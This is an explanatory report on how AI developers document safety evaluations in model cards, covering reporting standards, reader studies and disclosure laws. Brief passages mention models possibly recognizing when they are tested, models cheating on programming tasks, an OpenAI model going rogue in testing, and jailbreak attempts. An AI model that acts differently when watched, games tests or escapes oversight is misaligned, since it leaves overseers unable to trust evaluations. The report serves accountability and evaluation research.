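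Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. The company's argument against hidden misalignment rests on its alignment tests and on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes. That experience would still be some evidence if the tests were compromised, but a reader would then have reason to ask whether the tests of earlier models were compromised too.

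### What result would have changed the verdict

A test result supports a safety conclusion only if a different result could have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 card for o3 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, o3 nearly reached the maximum score on one of the four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model safe. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company considered the model weaker than an expert or safe despite being stronger.

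Anthropic published more thresholds, but Ho and Berg could not make sense of one of them. In a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times that score, or 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The card did not give the range of possible scores.

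The reasoning in the September 2026 card for Opus 5.5 is easier to follow. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified that model. A later model without those weaknesses would undermine the argument. But Anthropic's measure of them depends heavily on expert graders' opinions, and a series of modest improvements can add up. Mowshowitz expects a step change in some future model and is not convinced this method will detect it in advance.

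Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. A developer may have good reasons to revise a definition it has found unclear, but readers comparing safety conclusions from different months then need to know which definition applied to each.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material from the company, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still be very low. METR later updated the review and published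 both versions with an account of the differences.

### Precaution and reassurance

Critics of these tests sometimes agree with the decisions based on them. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in introducing stricter protections with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes that decision as precautionary. The model's results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific education.

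Uncertain evidence can justify a precaution like this one, because the developer only has to show that the danger is plausible, but it cannot justify a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to such claims, including those made about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and the CB-2 conclusions in Anthropic's recent cards.

Developers have acknowledged parts of the problem. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how help measured in a test translates to the real world. Its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, and it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. Such studies could fill the largest gap in the written tests, but their results could still be misleading. A simplified task in a fully equipped laboratory could overstate the danger, while a study lasting a few weeks could understate it because a real attacker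 might persist for years.

### Whether the safeguards work

Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, the safeguards matter more than the ability tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. To assess these safeguards, readers need to know how many dangerous requests they let through and how many harmless ones they block.

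Customers notice when a safeguard flags a harmless question, but not when it misses a dangerous one. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update after which the system passes about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. That is a large benefit to doctors and students, but the figure does not show whether more dangerous questions also reached the stronger model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily adopted a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people searched for one.

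A filter also protects only when it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap that the company disclosed in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that before April, someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired by one of its vendors for a role that involved trying to make models misbehave.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

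- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from other deliberate attempts to test the models' defences.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This inference is reasonable if Sonnet 5 rarely misses dangerous conversations, since staff would not have read the ones it missed. Testing the filters' accuracy could not have revealed the gap, because such a test only measures how well the filters work when they are running.

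### The STREAM reporting standard

Some of these weaknesses lie in the tests themselves, but others are missing information that a checklist could prompt developers to include. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed such a checklist for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups.

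| Group | Criteria | Example of what a card should state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
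| Comparison | 5 | How people scored, or why a human comparison was not feasible |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have overturned the conclusion |

A card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating whether a test's score could be strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent. To get the full point, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly and state whether it set them before the test. In one sample answer, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. If the model scored higher, more tests would be needed.

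STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous detail in two ways. A developer can black out parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, while leaving enough for readers to judge its difficulty. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about it in the card, which then loses no points for the omission.

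The three people who scored real cards for *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* had all helped write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so no single test is scored on all of them. OpenAI's best-reported test for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. If the best example of each criterion were taken from any of the three cards, 16 of 23 would be at least partly met, which suggests that developers could improve a lot by copying one another.

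None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, so it could partly meet the requirement to state such conditions by publishing them.

Missing details can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format where the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, progress that the easier format did not show.

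Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When the reviewers added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts had taken a harder format than the model.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor test. The first version also excludes trials with human participants, which now provide much of Anthropic's evidence on CB-2. A model card could therefore meet every criterion for its benchmarks while omitting the details of the trial that mattered most to the decision. The three scored cards date from spring 2025, and the reviewers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

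### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside auditors can verify only precise claims, and that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to confirm or disprove. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. She therefore thinks it is more urgent for companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible, than to carry out current plans for auditors to verify companies' safety claims.

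The standard she proposes is that readers may have to trust an investigator not to lie but should not have to trust the investigator's judgment. They should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions. She expects this to have three benefits:

- Companies could learn safety methods from one another in enough detail to copy them. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately.
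- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They have less to gain than company employees from rapid progress and might make different trade-offs between safety and speed.
- Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which is difficult when both publish only a verdict.

METR reviewed the February risk report with access to material that the public had not seen, so readers could not fully check its reasoning, although they could compare it with Anthropic's published argument. METR's report on the incident involving Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and her proposal is much more modest than the "total research transparency" she discussed in July. That plan, which Cotra (2026) attributes to the AI Futures Project in *Total research transparency would be nice*, would let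 everyone see nearly everything that any AI researcher could see.

Cotra is right that verifying a vague claim achieves little, but some useful claims are already precise. An auditor could check whether a biology filter is running for every group of users, which might have caught the gap in Anthropic's contractor chats. An auditor could also confirm that the company set its thresholds before it saw the results. Neither check requires a mature science of AI risk, so these audits can begin before the evidence she wants is available.

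The case for publishing everything is weakest in biology, because a detailed transcript could help an attacker. A transcript of a model cheating on a programming task usually could not, and most evidence about loss of control, the main subject of Cotra's argument, is of that safer kind. For biological evidence, independent confirmation of the withheld details is a better compromise, but it again means trusting the evaluator's judgment. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves and have no obligation to act on the findings. A statement that an outsider has seen the details is therefore more useful if it also covers who chose the tests and what the company did afterwards.

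A company may have a commercial reason to keep its elicitation methods secret, because competitors could use the same techniques to make their own products work better. But it would lose little by publishing the number of attempts or the size of the budget.

Publishing test material can also make the tests less reliable. BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web through papers and blog posts, and detailed descriptions of an alignment test could help later models recognize it. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing one representative example while a test is in use and the full material after they retire it. None of these reasons for withholding material applies to the range of possible scores or to the result that would have changed the developer's verdict.

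## What interviews and field studies show about writers and readers

Developers leave out some details that would be easy and safe to publish, such as the range of possible scores on a test. Interviews with people who run AI tests suggest that this is often because companies prioritize results that help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. There is less evidence about readers. Researchers have asked small groups what they want from test reports, and one team measured whether better model cards led to more downloads.

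### Why some results go unreported

In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, each for 45 to 90 minutes. The paper describes them as representatives of for-profit and non-profit model developers, but according to its list of participants, five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organization. Seven were in the United States. The questions covered social impact evaluations but not dangerous capabilities.

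One person who works on model design at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another company employee, who develops evaluations, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

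Hate speech and other sensitive content get more attention than bias and unequal performance, and the interviewees offered two explanations. A university researcher said companies worry about their reputations, and that toxic output already has a place in "the corporate risk management model", while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. A startup employee thought sensitive content was easier to define and measure. Both explanations fit the pattern in published cards, so the interviews do not show which matters more.

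Some gaps in model cards have practical causes. One evaluator described designing new test frameworks as "incredibly time consuming", and a non-profit employee cited a shortage of research staff. Developers that rent computing power may also lack the facts they need. For example, some providers will not even disclose a data center's zip code, which makes a model's environmental impact harder to estimate.

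These interviews are better evidence of possible reasons than of how common those reasons are. Reuel and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show participants charts of reporting trends before asking what had caused them. Some answers may therefore be informed guesses about the industry, like the remark that "companies" avoid the topic of the environment. The remarks about regulation and bias are stronger evidence because the speaker said "us" and "we", but the interviews were anonymous, so nobody can connect those remarks to a particular model card.

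The same priorities might explain why the leading companies write so much about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A failure in either area would be very damaging, and the companies' safety frameworks commit them to testing. But the companies may simply consider these the gravest risks, and Reuel and colleagues did not ask about their reasons.

The interviewees disagreed less about remedies. One wanted a high-quality framework and automated tools for measuring impact, and a non-profit employee said better reporting would require legislation. A PhD student said governments should get technical advice from people outside the companies, to keep the industry from controlling its own rules.

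### Help with the writing

Developers who want to write a full card may still struggle with parts of it. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study that found users had the most difficulty writing the sections on limitations and intended uses. A developer can copy much of the training section from the model's settings, but has to look for weaknesses before describing them.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues built DocML, a tool described in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023). It prompts data scientists to fill in the sections of a model card while they are developing the model, with particular attention to ethics, and helps them check the quality of what they have written. In a laboratory study, the tool improved documentation. Such prompts can help someone who would otherwise forget a section or put it off, but they are unlikely to change much at a company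 that has decided to play a subject down.

### What a former report writer has said

The leading companies employ people to produce their safety reports. One of them, David Robinson, publicly criticized OpenAI in October 2026 after leaving the company, where he had worked for three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports behind 12 launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his job as leading transparency work on the safety team.

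Robinson explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushes from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. A week later, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

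OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Constantin adds that, in the week of Robinson's essay, the company shelved the launch of a new Astra model after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. This is some evidence that test results can stop a release, but not that the tests are thorough enough.

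The passages Constantin quotes are about pace and care, and nobody in them accuses OpenAI of publishing a false result. A safety report can accurately describe rushed tests. If Robinson is right, readers should worry more about tests that nobody had time to run or repeat than about the numbers in a card.

He was in a good position to know, and giving up his job suggests he was sincere. But one resignation is weak evidence that a large company is careless, because even a careful employer will have some unhappy staff. In a hypothetical example, a careful company and a careless one each have 50 safety employees who decide independently whether to quit in public protest. Each employee has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year at the careful company and a 10% chance at the careless one. The chance of at least one protest that year is then 64% at the careful company and 99.5% at the careless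 one. A reader who first thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should, after one such protest, raise the probability of "careless" only to about 61%.

The complaint would be stronger evidence if several people made it. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, made a similar complaint to Robinson's when he left in 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four more departures from safety, ethics and alignment roles, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Staff leave for many reasons, so these departures should count as complaints only if the people who left made one.

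A memo from OpenAI's management supports the point about speed. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, quotes the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, telling staff in the memo that release cycles "have come down greatly". The memo also announced that the safety teams would report to a vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. This could give testers earlier access to new models, but it also puts them under a manager responsible for producing those models. The quotation is second-hand, but the pace is publicly visible, since OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only 75 days apart.

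The most useful testimony would be specific enough for OpenAI to confirm or deny. A former report writer could say how many days the team had with the final model, which planned tests it dropped for lack of time, and whether anyone removed an unfavorable result from a draft. General statements about culture or general assurances from the company can't provide these details.

### What readers ask for

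Model cards were meant for non-experts as well as engineers, and researchers were testing that idea before system cards became common. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed different versions of a card to 30 people for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). Some participants were experts, and others were analysts who used AI models at work without formal training in the field. Some versions let readers try the model as well as read about it. Participants thought aloud as they explored, and the researchers concluded that careful design and interactivity helped the non-experts navigate the cards.

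Between February and April 2026, the project behind *EVALUATION CARDS*, which combines public test results in one database, interviewed people who use such results. Reuel and colleagues report ten interviews in the abstract and 12 in the main text. Twelve is probably right, because the participant list has 12 entries. The lower figure may date from an earlier draft, since one passage describes the interviews as ongoing. Going by their job descriptions, seven participants did technical work and five worked on policy. Three of those five also ran or led evaluations. Of all 12 participants, six were in industry and four in government.

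Four concerns came up repeatedly.

| Concern | What readers wanted to know | Who raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run the same test again? | Nearly all technical readers and most policy readers |
| Completeness | Is there enough context to interpret the score? | Mainly policy readers |
| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the score? | All policy readers |
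| Comparability | Is it fair to compare scores from different setups or testers? | Readers in both groups |

All the policy readers also said that people in their field need clear conclusions, because they have little time to piece together technical details. Reuel and colleagues therefore built two views of the same data. If a test's settings are missing, the research view lists each missing setting, while the summary view includes one sentence saying that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The summary view also has a short note on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

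The participants' reactions were generally positive, though the tool's designers had recruited them through their own networks. A government evaluator preferred the tool to other ways of reviewing results, and the policy head of a non-profit said "it's huge" how much time it saved. The interviewers also asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how well the tool met their needs, but such ratings don't measure whether participants understood what they read. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that readers may mistake a high completeness score for a sign of a good test, and they plan more systematic testing with users. None of the 12 participants was an ordinary customer or a person whom a model had affected without their consent, two of the groups that Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to serve.

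The two sets of interviews help explain why readers' requests go unmet. Technical readers want the settings of each test, but a developer that puts adoption and regulation first has little reason to collect them unless customers refuse to buy without them. Government departments and large companies could change this by asking for particular settings before they sign a contract. The developer could then publish the settings it had recorded for one buyer with almost no extra work.

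### An experiment with 42 model cards

Popular models on Hugging Face tend to have longer cards. This may be because cards attract users, or because developers put more effort into cards for models that are already popular. To separate the two explanations, Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models in November 2022 and tracked their downloads.

The researchers chose from the site's 5,000 most downloaded models, taking only those from 2021 or 2022 that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One researcher, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each, or 28 hours in total. The team also randomly selected 92 control models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

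Comparing downloads before and after would not have been enough, because they might have risen anyway during a busy month on the site. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group that got cards. If downloads rose by 30% for models with new cards and by 10% for the controls, the estimated effect of the cards would be 20 percentage points. In the form that Liang and colleagues used, the method fits this equation to the data:

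Y = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the upload, so a model with a million downloads does not outweigh one with a thousand. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a card and 0 for controls. "After" is 1 for the three weeks after the upload and 0 for the three weeks before. The change in the control group is β₂, the change in the treated group is β₂ + β₃, and the estimated effect of the cards is β₃. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards.

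The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got two very different results.

| | Week of November 7 | Week of November 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that got cards | 26 | 16 |
| Change in their downloads | +2.2% | +29.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.5% to 5.9% | 10.6% to 47.5% |
| Change in the controls' downloads | +2.4% | No significant change |

In the earlier batch, downloads grew 0.2 percentage points less for models with new cards than for the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later batch, downloads of the models with new cards grew by 29.0%, significantly more than for the controls. That figure does not subtract any change in the controls' downloads. If those had grown by 2.4%, as in the earlier batch, the estimated effect would be 26.6 percentage points.

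Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, since fewer people would have been looking for models. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after both uploads. Any general slowdown should also have affected the control group, but its downloads went up.

The small size of the later batch is another reason for caution. If four of the 16 models had doubled their downloads and the other 12 had grown by 5%, the average would have been about 29%. Those four might have had especially good cards or become popular for an unrelated reason. Across all 42 models, downloads grew by an average of about 12% before subtracting the controls, and nearly nine-tenths of that growth came from the later batch. Quoting only the 29.0% would therefore be selective reporting. Liang and colleagues describe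 the overall effect as moderate and call for larger randomized studies.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people had understood the cards. A new card may make a model look better maintained, or its wording may make the model appear in more searches. Someone can also download a model after reading only the example code. A good card should also prevent some downloads, such as when a hospital learns from the limitations section that a model is unreliable on children's scans and looks for a different one.

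The result is also hard to apply to the leading companies' system cards. The experiment covered models that anyone could download in 2022, and most of them had little other documentation. People who use ChatGPT or Claude do not choose a model by comparing pages on Hugging Face, and many will never open a 28,000-word card.

A better experiment would test the decisions people make using model cards. Researchers could describe a task, such as sorting job applications, and ask people to choose between two models, one of them unsuitable because of a documented weakness. They would randomly give each participant one of two versions of the cards, then compare the share in each group who chose the unsuitable model. If a better card reduced that share from 40% to 30%, a study with about 350 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same design could compare a full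 system card with its four-page summary.

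## Late and missing cards, and what the law requires

A card can influence someone's choice of model only if it is available when they choose. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a card, and critics could do little except point to the companies' voluntary promises. The European Union and California have since made some disclosure compulsory, and New York will do so on January 1, 2027. In 2026, the main disputes have been about what published cards leave out.

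| Model and release | What happened | Company's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Card came 22 days later | It was a preview, and a fuller report would follow |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No card at launch | An adviser denied that xAI had skipped dangerous-capability tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Card published, but a watchdog alleged missing safeguards | The model lacked the autonomy that would have required them |
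| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Cards published without promised risk tiers | OpenAI is "confident" that it complies with the law |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 2026 | Card relies on danger tests of another model | Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same series |

### Three releases without a card in 2025

Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card on April 16. The card was six pages long, and Fortune reports that an AI governance expert called its safety information "meager". Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was ready, and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

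The commitments were pledges to the White House in 2023, an international code of conduct from the same year, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In Seoul, they agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics help assess their models' risks. When Fortune (2025) asked Google whether it had given the model to US or British government evaluators, the company did not answer directly.

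According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the original card did not mention outside testing, and on April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Readers waited five months, until August, to learn that the UK AI Security Institute had been one of the testers. Google DeepMind disclosed this to Fortune (2025) after British lawmakers had accused the company of a breach of trust.

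Google could argue that its late card still fulfilled the pledge to report publicly on a model's capabilities, because that pledge sets no deadline. This defence is weaker for the pledge to explain who had taken part in the testing, because Google left that out of the card it eventually published.

OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, which it released on April 14, 2025. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report that AllSides (2025) reprinted. The White House pledges covered only models more powerful than those already available, so this was a reasonable reading of them. But a less capable model can still have weak safeguards. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. On jailbreak prompts collected from people, it scored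 0.96. Both figures would have been useful to a company that had built GPT-4.1 into a product in April.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety before release and document the findings, and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, according to Futurism. Nobody outside xAI could tell who was right, which is the ambiguity that disclosure theory predicts when a developer stays silent.

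The following month, xAI published a safety framework and its first model card. Under the framework, a model's dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, and its card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. Outsiders could see that xAI had exceeded its own lax limit only because the company had published both numbers. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

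### Disputes over published cards in 2026

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law several times. One allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. A company that interprets its own rule in the same document in which it applies the rule can always conclude that it complied,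 even if it is sincere.

The later allegations concern missing risk tiers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that commits it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI instead used the categories of its older Preparedness Framework, which do not include loss of control. The company told Forlini that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer one explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

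The Astra card's alignment chapter contains much of the evidence a reader would need on loss of control. But the newer framework ties each tier to particular precautions, so without a tier readers cannot check whether OpenAI took the precautions it promised. Either OpenAI assigned tiers and withheld the results of its own assessments, or it never assigned them and may have failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that the older categories serve the same purpose, but this is hard to argue for loss of control.

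Google's Gemini 3.5 cards have a different kind of gap, since some rely on safety tests of other models. Google published the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May. The frontier safety section of the card for the smaller Flash-Lite model (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*) refers readers to an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* does the same for a translation model, on the grounds that it is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached none of the company's danger thresholds. The August version of that card (Google DeepMind, 2026) also cites tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was still delayed when Google released Flash-Lite, according to The Decoder, so the series then had no counterpart to the full safety report Google had issued for Gemini 3 Pro.

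Relying on tests of a stronger model saves money and makes sense for a translation tool. It is less safe for a specialized model, which can be weaker overall but better at something dangerous. The same series includes 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google restricted to governments and partners because of its potential risks. A card that relies on another model's results should therefore show that the new model is weaker in each dangerous area as well as on average.

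### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available for others to use. The report must include the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

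Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Their transparency reports must also summarize four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for that model

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a developer can include all this in a model card or system card, so most leading companies did not need a new kind of document.

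SB 53 defines a "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Bias, privacy and wrong medical answers fall outside this definition, so SB 53 does not address the largest gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in release reports.

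SB 53 requires developers to publish, but it doesn't require them to report any particular metric. A developer can choose its own tests and thresholds and summarize the results in a paragraph, without giving the number of attempts, the computing budget or the margin of error. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company runs ten tests of its safeguards against bioweapons requests and describes only the three best. That would break no rule about metrics, but it could violate the ban on misleading statements if the other seven results would have changed a reader's view of the risk.

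The good-faith exception protects developers that make honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's incorrect description of its grading or OpenAI's faulty HealthBench run. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. If they do, they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The excuses from 2025 would now be harder to use. SB 53 has an exception for giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a "preview" that anyone can use for everyday work would be hard to fit into it. The claim that a model is "not a frontier model" can now be tested against a training compute threshold, but readers usually cannot apply the test because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the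 definition, considering among other factors whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires similar transparency reports. The law firm Davis Polk lists several differences:

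| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Large developers file one with the state and renew it every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Further rules | No general power for an agency to add detail | The Department of Financial Services can write them |

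Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, and can fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. New York's power to write further rules may matter more for cards, because the state could use it to define what a "summary" of test results has to contain. California largely leaves that to the developer.

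The EU's AI Act requires more detail, but developers have to make less of it public. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation on how they built and tested a model, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They also have to give information about the model to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Google has until August 2027 to meet these requirements for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it released the model before they took effect.

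Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The documentation for these models must cover evaluation results, metrics and methods, but the EU requires developers to report them to a regulator, not the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests.

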